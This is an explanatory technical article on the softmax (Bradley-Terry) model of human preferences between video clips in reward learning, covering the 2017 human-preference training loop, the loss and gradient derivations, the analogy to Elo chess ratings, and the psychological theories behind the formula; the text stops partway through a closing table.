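# The softmax model of human preferences between video clips in reward learning

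## Teaching an agent by comparing clips

The softmax model of human preferences is a formula for predicting which of two short videos of behaviour a person will prefer. Engineers use it in reward learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program infers from people's judgements what it should do. The formula is convenient to compute with, but it is based on an assumption about how people choose that could be wrong.

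The setting is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The learner is the *agent*. At each step it receives an observation (the pixels of a video game, say, or the joint angles of a robot) and takes an action, and the rule by which it picks the action is its *policy*, nowadays usually a neural network. Each step also brings a *reward*, a single number. A *reward function* is the rule that assigns this number to what the agent observed and did. In the game Pong an obvious choice is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 the rest of the time. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run of behaviour, usually with later rewards counting for less:

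$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t \, r(o_t, a_t)$$

Here $r(o_t, a_t)$ is the reward for observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 or slightly less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

All of this assumes that somebody can write down the reward function. That takes one line of code for Pong, but nobody knows how to do it for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the examples given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A rough approximation often produces an agent that scores well while doing something nobody wanted. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes how, in practice, engineers tinker with the function until the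 behaviour looks acceptable. Sometimes a person can demonstrate the task instead, but not if the agent is a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's.

Recognising good behaviour is often much easier than specifying it. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), for example, a simulated one-legged robot learns to do backflips. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a factor that included small bonuses for height and a couple of other quantities. It worked, but they found the backflip much less elegant than one learned from about 900 human judgements, which took a person less than an hour.

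Deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to reward directly. So the 2017 system uses human judgements to train a second neural network, which then computes the rewards for the rest.

### The 2017 training loop

Christiano and colleagues, a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind, ran three processes at the same time.

In one process, the agent plays an Atari game or moves a simulated robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy. The algorithm works as it would with a real reward, except that the number it receives at each step is the *predicted reward*, the reward network's output for that moment of behaviour. The agent has no access to the true score. On the Atari games, the researchers blacked out the part of the screen that displays the score so that the reward network could not learn to read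 it.

Meanwhile, another process cuts pairs of *clips* out of the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, the *rater*. A clip (usually called a "segment" in the technical papers) is a short sequence of observations and actions, which the rater sees as video. To choose the pairs, the system trains three reward networks on different samples of the rater's answers, draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and keeps those on which the networks disagree most. This heuristic was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

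The remaining process fits the reward network to the raters' answers. The network predicts a reward for every step of both clips in a pair, and the system sums the rewards within each clip to get its *partial return*. It then converts the difference between the two partial returns into a probability that the rater prefers one clip to the other. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual answers more probable. The predicted rewards are therefore latent quantities, which raters never state or see, fitted to best account for their choices. The agent immediately starts using the updated network, and its behaviour changes, producing new clips for raters to compare.

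Collecting comparisons throughout training matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected every answer at the start, performance was poor, because the network had captured only part of the true reward and the agent then maximised that part. In Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to long rallies that repeated the same pattern. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the work, explains that the agent keeps exploring and reaches situations no rater has judged, where the network may overestimate the reward. To keep up with the agent without asking raters too many questions, the system asked many early and then fewer, at about half the rate once the agent had twice as much experience.

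Raters reviewed only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour, by DeepMind's estimate. Teaching the backflip took one person less than an hour, during which the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. On eight simulated robot tasks, the agent came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 human answers. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 answers, the agent did better at the driving game Enduro than the same kind of agent with access to the score, but it never got past the first level of Qbert.

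### What the rater does

Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a description of the task in a sentence or two and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs. Each clip lasted between one and two seconds, and an average answer took three to five seconds, so an experiment used up between half an hour and five hours of somebody's time. (Not every rater was an outsider. The answers for the backflip and the other newly invented behaviours came from the researchers themselves, as did those for two of the standard robot tasks.)

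Raters were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they could see. The instructions for the simulated robots listed priorities. For the one-legged hopper, movement to the right came first, and height was the tiebreaker. Atari raters had to play the game for five minutes before starting. They were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, and so to give no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level.

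The two videos had four buttons below them, each with an arrow-key shortcut. The database stored each usable answer as the two clips plus a pair of weights that add up to 1.

| Button | Key | Record (left clip, right clip) |
|---|---|---|
| Left is better | left | (1, 0) |
| Right is better | right | (0, 1) |
| It's a tie | up | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Can't tell | down | none; the pair drops out |

The answers in the last two rows are easy to confuse. A tie is evidence that pulls the partial returns of the two clips towards each other, whereas "can't tell" has no effect on the reward network. Raters were instructed to use "can't tell" only when truly confused.

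Recent interfaces look much the same. In *STAIR* (2025), the authors themselves were the raters. They watched clips of about one second and had three options, with no separate button for confusion. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose with the left and right arrow keys and pressed the space bar for "equal", though the researchers encouraged them to avoid that answer.

### Why comparisons, and why clips

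A rater could instead score each clip out of ten. Christiano and colleagues decided against this mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They report this as practical experience, not as a measurement, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes the greater ease of comparing as something the field assumes. However, Kharyal and colleagues, who favour ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people reported less mental effort when rating single behaviours than when comparing pairs. They also point out that a comparison conveys only one bit, which doesn't show how much better the winner was or whether both clips were terrible.

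Christiano and colleagues measured how the two kinds of answer affect learning by replacing the person with a *synthetic rater*, a program with access to the true reward. In the ordinary condition, the program picked the clip with the higher true total. In the alternative, it gave the total itself, and the reward network learned to predict that number by regression, minimising the squared error. On the simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better. This is a little surprising, since exact totals contain more information than a comparison. They attribute this to the size of the rewards, which varies a great deal in these tasks and makes the totals hard to fit, whereas comparisons smooth out most of that variation. The Atari experiments had already reduced rewards to little more than their sign, so this difficulty did not arise. The two methods still gave clearly different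 results there, but neither was consistently better.

So the experiment supports comparisons for a narrower reason than the one that motivated them. The synthetic scores were perfect, so the experiment didn't test human consistency. A better way of rescaling the totals might also have narrowed the gap on the robot tasks.

The case for clips over single frames is better supported, at least for robots, where the researchers tested it. When they shortened the clips to a single step and kept the number of synthetic answers the same, performance fell sharply. They judged that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. They got more information per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. This makes sense because the network has to spread a single judgment of a 25-step clip across 25 predicted rewards.

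The time raters need also affects the choice of clip length. With very short clips, raters needed a while to understand what they were looking at, so shortening the clip further saved almost no time. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the clip. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest length in this range and settled on 1.5 seconds for the robots (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds for Atari (25 steps). They suspected that the failure at Qbert with human raters came partly from short clips of that game being confusing.

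More recent theory also suggests that clips should be neither too short nor too long. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) derives an error bound with this implication for a method that learns a policy from comparisons without a reward network, and a small experiment in the paper gave a consistent result.

### Before 2017 and since

Earlier researchers had also asked for comparisons. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used pairs of short clips that began from the same state, with a simulated expert who preferred whichever clip was closer to a hidden target policy. The same year, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *APRIL*, had a programmed stand-in for an expert rank each whole run of behaviour against the best one so far. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for two small problems: driving an underpowered car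 up a hill and setting drug doses in a simulated cancer treatment. Christiano and colleagues dropped the common starting state and used human raters and deep networks. By showing short clips instead of whole runs, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues for less than ten times the human effort.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) credit the 2017 paper with popularising the standard method, which by then had also become the main way of fine-tuning language models. In work on robots and games, the field is now called preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) calls the 2017 set-up the "standard PbRL framework". *PrefO2O* (October 2026) still uses the same ingredients: a pair of clips, a reward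 network that scores each step, a sum over each clip, and a probability from the Bradley-Terry model, which is the softmax rule named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952.

The variations are mostly small. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) discounts later steps within the clip, which the 2017 formula does not. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) adds a temperature, a number that sets how sharply the probability changes with the gap in reward. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward network with a blend of several, then puts the blended sums through the same formula and records a tie as 0.5, as in 2017. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the human rater with a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text.

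In a bigger departure, some of this work, including that of Yuan and colleagues, no longer runs the three processes together. It fits the reward network once, to a fixed collection of clips and answers, and then trains the policy on recorded behaviour. Researchers have kept the formula more often than the loop. Assmus and colleagues, who propose a different preference model, wrote in August 2026 that most of the literature has assumed the model based on partial return.

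## How a preference probability is computed

The calculation takes the frames of two clips and produces the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first clip. Only the first step needs a neural network. The rest is simple arithmetic, and basic calculus then shows how a rater's answer changes the network.

### From pixels to a sum

On the Atari games, the reward network of Christiano and colleagues takes in four consecutive screen images of 84 by 84 pixels, which together show motion, such as the direction of the ball in Pong. The images pass through four convolutional layers, which respond to small local patterns, then a layer of 64 units, and finally a single output, the predicted reward for that moment. For the simulated robots, a simpler network with two layers of 64 units takes in the robot's observation and action.

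The network processes each step separately, so a 25-step Atari clip produces 25 numbers. Their sum is the partial return. The rest of this section uses two invented clips of three steps each as an example.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Partial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Clip B | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Every step has the same weight, so if the three moments of clip A came in a different order and the network gave them the same rewards, the sum would still be 1.5. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that this models a rater who doesn't care when things happen within the clip. They add that discounting, or inferring from the answers how the rater discounts, would also have been reasonable.

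A rater might care about timing. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that tests preference-based methods on synthetic raters, includes one that gives more weight to the end of the clip, as a person with a short memory might. Each step back from the end multiplies the weight by 0.9. For clips A and B, the sums become 1.33 and 0.40, and the final probability drops only from 0.73 to 0.72. But in a clip of 25 steps, the first step would have only 8% of the weight of the last.

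### From two sums to a probability

The next step is to turn 1.5 and 0.5 into a probability. Clip A's share of the total is 1.5 out of 2, or 75%, but a share can serve as the probability only when neither partial return is negative. If clip B had a partial return of −0.5, clip A's share would be 1.5 out of 1, or 150%.

The softmax model avoids the problem by exponentiating both sums first, since the exponential of any number is positive. Here $e^{1.5} = 4.48$ and $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, which together make 6.13. Clip A's share is 4.48/6.13 = 0.731, and clip B gets the remaining 0.269. In general, if $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two partial returns,

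$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the rater prefers clip A.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, spell out how to simplify this. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{R_A}$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R_B}/e^{R_A}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

The last expression is the logistic function of $R_A - R_B$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the difference is zero. The probability depends only on the difference between the two partial returns, so partial returns of 1.5 and 0.5 give the same probability as 101.5 and 100.5, or −7 and −8. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the probability unchanged if both clips have the same number of steps. Knox and colleagues assume equal lengths, and Lee and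 colleagues never compare clips of different lengths.

It can be easier to think in odds. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the other answer, and under this model they are

$$\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = e^{R_A - R_B}$$

The log-odds of preferring one clip to the other equal the difference in their partial returns. A difference of one unit of predicted reward therefore corresponds to odds of 2.72 to 1 in favor of the clip with the higher return, and each further unit multiplies those odds by 2.72.

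| Difference in partial return | Odds | Probability of the higher clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 |

Increasing the difference from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 23 percentage points, whereas increasing it from 3 to 5 adds only four. Doubling every reward in the worked example would double the difference and raise the probability from 0.731 to 0.881, so the scale of the rewards represents how predictable the rater's answers are. Knox and colleagues therefore mostly leave out the separate temperature that some versions of the formula include.

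### Scoring a prediction

A newly initialised network gives more or less arbitrary rewards, and so arbitrary probabilities. Training needs a measure of how badly these probabilities fit the answers that raters gave. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

$$L = -\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) - \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)$$

The weights $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two numbers stored with the answer, for example (1, 0) if the rater picked clip A. The total loss is the sum of the losses for all comparisons in the database.

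When the rater picks one of the clips, one weight is zero and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the rater picks clip A and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if the rater picks clip B. The two losses differ by exactly 1, the difference in partial return, because the log-odds equal that difference. For a pair with a difference of 5, the loss is 0.007 for the expected answer and 5.007 for the unexpected one.

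A tie between clips A and B has a loss of 0.813, the average of the loss when A is preferred and the loss when B is preferred. Training can reduce this loss by bringing the partial returns closer together, but not below ln 2 ≈ 0.693, its value when they are equal.

Since logarithms turn products into sums, minimising the total loss is the same as maximising the probability of the whole set of answers, if each answer is independent of the others. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches how often raters actually choose each clip. Suppose that raters shown many pairs like A and B choose the first clip 73.1% of the time. A network that predicts a difference of 1, which gives a probability of 73.1%, has an average loss of 0.582 per comparison. If it predicted a difference of 0, the average would be 0.693. With a difference of 3 it would be 0.855, because the less common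 answers would add much more to the loss.

If the database contains a single comparison, between A and B, and the rater picked A, then widening the gap between their predicted rewards always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best. Two things stop the gap from growing indefinitely: other answers for which a wider gap raises the loss, and the limits that engineers put on the network.

### How an answer changes the predicted rewards

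Training reduces the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and the training algorithm uses it to move each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Let $d = R_A - R_B$ and let $P$ be the logistic function of $d$. The slope of the logistic function is $P(1-P)$, and $\mu_B = 1 - \mu_A$. Differentiating the loss gives

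$$\frac{dL}{dd} = -\mu_A \frac{P(1-P)}{P} + (1-\mu_A)\frac{P(1-P)}{1-P} = P - \mu_A$$

So the gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. The partial return of clip A is a plain sum of its rewards, so raising any one of them raises $d$ by the same amount. Every reward in clip A therefore has the gradient $P - \mu_A$, and every reward in clip B has the gradient $\mu_A - P$.

In the worked example, $P$ is 0.731. If the rater picks clip A, the gradient for each of its rewards is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. Descent goes against the gradient, so it raises all three of clip A's rewards and lowers all three of clip B's, each with a strength of 0.269. If the rater picks clip B, descent lowers clip A's rewards and raises clip B's with a strength of 0.731. A tie also lowers clip A's rewards and raises clip B's, but with a strength of 0.231.

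If the rater picked clip B and the six rewards could be adjusted independently, moving each by a tenth of the push would lower clip A's rewards to 0.327, 0.827 and 0.127 and raise clip B's to 0.573, 0.173 and −0.027. The difference between the sums would shrink from 1 to 0.561, and the predicted probability of clip A would fall from 0.731 to 0.637.

Surprising answers have the strongest effect. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), which uses the same objective to make expert behaviour score higher than bad examples, notes that the largest gradient comes from pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. This is efficient if the answers are right, but it also gives mistakes a lot of influence. On a pair with a difference of 5, the expected answer pushes each reward by 0.007 and a mistaken one by 0.993, about 150 times as much. Christiano and colleagues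 reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

### Where credit for single moments comes from

Training pushes the predicted rewards for all three steps of clip A up equally, even if the rater chose the clip only because of something that happened in step 2. The rater's answer doesn't show which step mattered, and the loss depends only on the sum of each clip's predicted rewards. Rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for clip A would therefore fit the answer just as well as 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2.

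The information has to come from other comparisons that share some steps. Suppose all predicted rewards start at zero, so each clip in a pair has a probability of one half of being preferred, and the database contains two answers. In the first, clip A was preferred to clip B. In the second, clip B was preferred to clip C, which is identical to clip A except in its second step. The combined effect of the two answers on the predicted rewards is as follows.

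| Moment | From "A beats B" | From "B beats C" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 3, common to A and C | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Step 2 of clip A | +0.5 | | +0.5 |
| Step 2 of clip C | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| All steps of clip B | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

Neither answer singled out the second step, yet together they change only the rewards for the moments that set clips A and C apart.

Real clips hardly ever overlap this neatly, since two stretches of Atari play rarely contain identical frames. The network has to make up for that by generalising. Its rewards are not free numbers, because they all come from the same weights. If $\theta$ stands for those weights, the gradient for one comparison is

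$$\nabla_\theta L = (P - \mu_A)\left(\sum_{t \in A} \nabla_\theta \hat r_t - \sum_{t \in B} \nabla_\theta \hat r_t\right)$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$. An adjustment that raises the reward for one image of a ball passing the opponent's paddle will tend to raise it for similar images in other clips. Features that occur equally often in both clips largely cancel out in the bracket. Over hundreds of comparisons, the features that regularly appear in the preferred clip and not in the other one accumulate reward.

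This works only as far as the comparisons separate the possible causes. If the robot always raises its arm when it moves forward, no number of answers about such clips will show which the raters liked, and the network may reward either one or a mixture. Finding the cause is harder in long tasks. *VaDar* (2026), which looks at preferences between complete runs, says the approach has difficulty assigning consistent values for progress over many steps and can need a large dataset to learn a good reward. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem by supplementing many comparisons with a few successful demonstrations.

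### Three networks and the choice of the next question

The robots' reward network has 4,096 weights between its two hidden layers alone, and Christiano and colleagues fitted it to as few as 350 answers. A network with that many weights can fit its training answers closely and still predict new ones badly. The researchers took several precautions against this, including averaging an ensemble of three reward networks.

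Each network in the ensemble gets its own version of the database. If there are 700 answers, the system draws one at random 700 times, putting it back each time, so some answers turn up more than once and others not at all. On average, a draw misses a fraction $1/e$ of the answers, about 37%. Christiano and colleagues hold out this fraction for each network as a validation set, presumably the answers that its draw missed.

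The validation set of held-out answers is used to adjust a penalty on large weights. If the validation loss rises above 1.5 times the training loss, the network is memorising and the penalty should increase. If the ratio falls below 1.1, the penalty can probably be relaxed. Training for some tasks also included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

The three networks can produce outputs of quite different sizes, and in a simple average the network with the largest outputs would dominate. The system therefore normalises each network's rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, then averages the three to get the agent's reward. The standard deviation can be chosen for convenience because the zero point and scale of a learned reward are arbitrary. It was 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games, where the smaller value let the researchers keep the training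 settings that suited the real game scores.

The system also uses the ensemble to find the pairs on which the networks' predictions differ most. Each of the three networks computes a preference probability for each candidate pair, and the system measures the variance of the three probabilities. If the networks predict differences in partial return of 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 0.731, 0.500 and 0.269, with a variance of 0.036. If all three predicted a difference of 0, the average probability would still be 0.5, but the variance would be zero and the system would pass over the pair.

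The variance of the probabilities can be very different from the variance of the rewards. Predicted reward differences of 5, 4 and 3 are as far apart as 1, 0 and −1, but they give probabilities of 0.993, 0.982 and 0.953. The variance of these probabilities is less than a hundredth of the variance of the probabilities for 1, 0 and −1. This is reasonable, because all three networks predict the same answer and the rater would most likely confirm it.

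Random pairs sometimes worked better in 2017, perhaps because the networks can disagree about a pair that has little bearing on what the agent should do. Three networks are also very few for estimating a variance. According to Christiano and colleagues, the ideal is to choose the question whose answer has the highest expected value for the learner. The evidence against the method is thin, however, because the curves come from synthetic raters and average only five runs per robot task and three per game.

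Lee and colleagues got a more favourable result on a simulated four-legged robot with a later learning algorithm called PEBBLE. Over ten runs, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement worked better than choosing them at random. Choosing the pairs for which a single network's predicted probability was closest to one half also worked better than random choice. This method would include pairs that all the networks in an ensemble agree are close to one half, which are not selected under the variance criterion. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible brought no improvement over random choice.

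Some of the synthetic raters in this experiment declared a tie whenever two clips had nearly the same true return. The methods that selected uncertain pairs received more of these ties than the other methods but, unexpectedly, still produced better agents. Lee and colleagues think the network learns a lot from an uncertain pair even when the answer is a tie. The result is for one robot, so it doesn't overturn the mixed findings of 2017, but it suggests that the benefit of selecting uncertain pairs depends on the task and the learning algorithm.

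### The comparison with chess ratings

Christiano and colleagues compare predicted reward to the Elo system, which gives every chess player a rating and estimates the result of a game from the difference between two ratings. In its common modern form, a player who is $D$ points ahead has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. This is the logistic function again, with 10 in place of $e$ and the difference divided by 400. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

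Writing the power of 10 as a power of $e$ converts Elo points into units of reward. Since $10^{-D/400} = e^{-D \ln 10/400}$, a rating difference of $D$ corresponds to a difference in partial return of $D \ln 10/400$, or $D/173.7$. One unit of reward therefore equals about 174 Elo points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same figure for the scale of the Elo formula. Clip A, which is one unit ahead of clip B, is like a chess player rated 1,674 facing one rated 1,500.

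Work on language models uses the same conversion. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) converts the scores of its preference model, the counterpart of a reward network for written answers, to Elo points by multiplying them by 174. *CodeClash* (2025), a tournament-based software-engineering benchmark, fits strengths with the Bradley-Terry model, then multiplies them by $400/\ln 10$ only to make them easier to read.

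Mixing up the two bases gives quite different probabilities. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) explains that replacing 10 with $e$ requires replacing 400 with 173.7. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a table for chatbot rankings uses base $e$ but keeps the 400, so a 400-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, compared with 91% on the standard scale.

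The original Elo system used a normal distribution rather than a logistic formula. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of $200\sqrt{2}$, or about 283 points, and the stronger player's expected score is the probability that this difference is in their favour. The regulations of FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, still contain a table of expected scores that follows this curve. An older FIDE handbook page, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the logistic formula as a close approximation to the official tables.

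| Lead in Elo points | Difference in reward units | Logistic formula | FIDE table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.640 | 0.64 |
| 174 | 1.00 | 0.731 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 1.15 | 0.760 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 2.30 | 0.909 | 0.92 |
| 600 | 3.45 | 0.969 | 0.98 |
| 800 | 4.61 | 0.990 | 1.00 |

The two formulas agree closely for rating differences up to about 200 points. Beyond that, the logistic formula gives the weaker side a better chance. Elo also considered the logistic curve as an alternative basis for ratings. He started his derivation from the rating difference at which the odds are $e$ to 1, which corresponds to a difference of exactly one unit of reward in the softmax model.

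Elo ratings are also updated much as a reward model is trained. After each game, a player's rating changes by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score, $E$ is the expected score and $K$ is a constant that FIDE sets at 20 for most established players below 2,400. The difference $S - E$ corresponds to the label minus the predicted probability, so with the logistic formula each update is a step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. A player rated 174 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.731. If that player loses, the rating drops by 20 × 0.731, or about 15 points, and the opponent gains as much if $K$ is the same for both. Similarly, when the rater picked clip B, the training step pushed clip A's predicted reward down and clip B's up.

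Unlike a chess player, a clip has no stored rating and may appear in only one comparison. The reward network computes its partial return each time, and an answer about any other clip can change the result, whereas a chess player's loss doesn't alter the rating of a stranger with a similar style. The 2017 Atari system trained its reward network repeatedly on the most recent 3,000 answers, so that new answers would still affect the network after the database had grown large.

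## What the softmax claims about human choice

The softmax formula predicts a rater's answers only if people choose between clips in a particular way. Psychologists and economists studied that way of choosing long before anyone trained a reward network. They derived the same formula both from a consistency condition on choice probabilities and from a description of noisy judgement.

### Luce's choice axiom

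The consistency condition comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. Suppose a café sells coffee, tea and milk. Under Luce's axiom, the probability that a customer orders coffee equals the probability that they order a hot drink of either kind, multiplied by the probability that they pick coffee on a day when the café has no milk. In general,

$$p(a, S) = p(a, T)\,p(T, S)$$

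where $p(a, S)$ is the probability of choosing option $a$ from the set $S$, and $T$ is any smaller set within $S$ that contains $a$. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to apply: the odds of coffee against tea do not depend on what else is on the menu. Economists know this as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The softmax follows in a few lines. Assume that no option ever has a probability of zero, let $S$ contain every option, and write $v(a)$ for $p(a, S)$. When a person chooses between $a$ and $b$ alone, the odds must be the same as in the full set, $v(a)/v(b)$. The two probabilities also have to add up to 1, so

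$$p(a, \{a, b\}) = \frac{v(a)}{v(a) + v(b)}$$

Each option therefore behaves as if it had a fixed positive strength. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes the remaining step, which is to write that strength as the exponential of a reward. This step assumes nothing more about people, since every positive number is the exponential of some real number. It adds an assumption only when the reward has to be a particular quantity, such as a sum over the steps of a clip.

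Raters in the 2017 system see only two clips at a time, and for a single pair the axiom allows any choice probability except 0 or 1. Beyond that, it constrains their choices only because the same clip, or a very similar one, can appear in several pairs and must have the same strength each time.

### Reward plus noise

The other derivation starts from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 proposal that looking at an option produces an impression of its worth, which varies from one occasion to the next, and that people pick the option that makes the stronger impression. Economists call this kind of account a random utility model. For clips, the impression is the partial return plus noise.

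The probabilities depend on how the noise is distributed. The softmax results if the noise for each clip is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high values. The probability that Gumbel noise falls below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. To find how often clip A wins, take each value $x$ that A's impression might have, multiply its probability density by the probability that B's impression is lower, and add up the results:

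$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{R_A - x} \exp\left(-e^{R_A - x}\right) \exp\left(-e^{R_B - x}\right) dx$$

Substituting $s = e^{-x}$ turns this into a simple exponential integral:

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{R_A}\, e^{-s\left(e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}\right)}\, ds = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a reason to assume that the noise in human choices is Gumbel. If someone choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Yellott proved that within Thurstone's framework only Gumbel noise guarantees this for any number of copies. He also proved that only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's axiom when people choose among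 three options as well as two. With pairs alone, some other distributions give exactly the same probabilities, so no amount of data from two-clip comparisons could show that a rater's noise is Gumbel.

Thurstone used the normal distribution, but he regarded this as provisional and suggested trying triangular noise. With the right spread, normal noise gives almost the same curve as the softmax. Bower (1960), in *Response Strengths and Choice Probability*, wrote that the two curves usually differ by less than one percentage point, and estimated that it would take thousands of observations of every pair to tell which was right.

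The softmax and the closest-fitting normal curve diverge on easy comparisons. At a difference of 5 in partial return, the softmax predicts the unexpected answer about once in 150 comparisons, and the normal curve predicts it about once in 600. At a difference of 8, the figures are one in 3,000 and one in several hundred thousand. This matters in training because answers with very low predicted probability cause large changes to the model. A mistaken answer at a difference of 5 produces a gradient on each predicted reward of magnitude 0.99 under the softmax and about 1.9 under the normal curve. The magnitude can never exceed 1 under the softmax, but it keeps growing with the difference under the normal curve. An engineer worried about careless raters therefore has a practical reason to prefer the softmax, whatever the true shape of the noise.

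Bower also reached Luce's ratio, by watching rats at a fork in a maze. In his model, the rat looks at one of the two alleys at random. It then either enters, with a probability that depends on the alley, or looks away and starts again. If it enters on 30% of its looks at the black alley and 10% of its looks at the white one, it ends up in the black alley 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, of the time. The model also predicted how often the rats looked back and forth before moving. A person glancing between two videos might decide in a similar way. But the ratio holds only if both sides get equal attention. A rater who looks left more often would choose the left clip more often than its reward warrants.

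### The names, and the rationality parameter

The formula has several names. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the ratio for pairs in 1952 as a statistical method for ranking items from comparisons, which needed no theory of the mind. In Roger Shepard's 1957 work on how people confuse similar stimuli, the tendency to confuse two things falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Psychologists call the combination of this exponential and Luce's ratio the "Luce-Shepard choice rule", while the machine-learning term is "softmax".

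"Boltzmann rational", common in robotics, comes from physics. In a system at a given temperature, the probability of a state is proportional to the exponential of minus its energy divided by the temperature. Putting reward in place of negative energy gives the softmax, and the inverse of the temperature becomes the rationality parameter $\beta$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(R_A - R_B)}}$$

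With $\beta = 0$, the rater chooses either clip with probability one half, whatever the clips show. With $\beta = 1$, the formula is the one that Christiano and colleagues used, and a difference of one unit in partial return gives a 73% chance of choosing the clip with the higher return. With $\beta = 5$, the same difference gives a 99.3% chance. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, this probability approaches 1 however small the difference, and only exact ties remain at one half.

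Since rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing $\beta$, $\beta$ measures a person's rationality only if something else fixes the size of the rewards. Knox and colleagues note that a separate parameter is still useful when the training loss contains other terms that involve the reward, because rescaling the reward would change those terms, whereas changing $\beta$ affects only the predicted choices.

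### Four premises

Both derivations package several claims about people together. They can fail separately, and each would leave its own trace in the answers.

| Premise | Answers that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Each clip has one number, the same in every comparison | Most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A |
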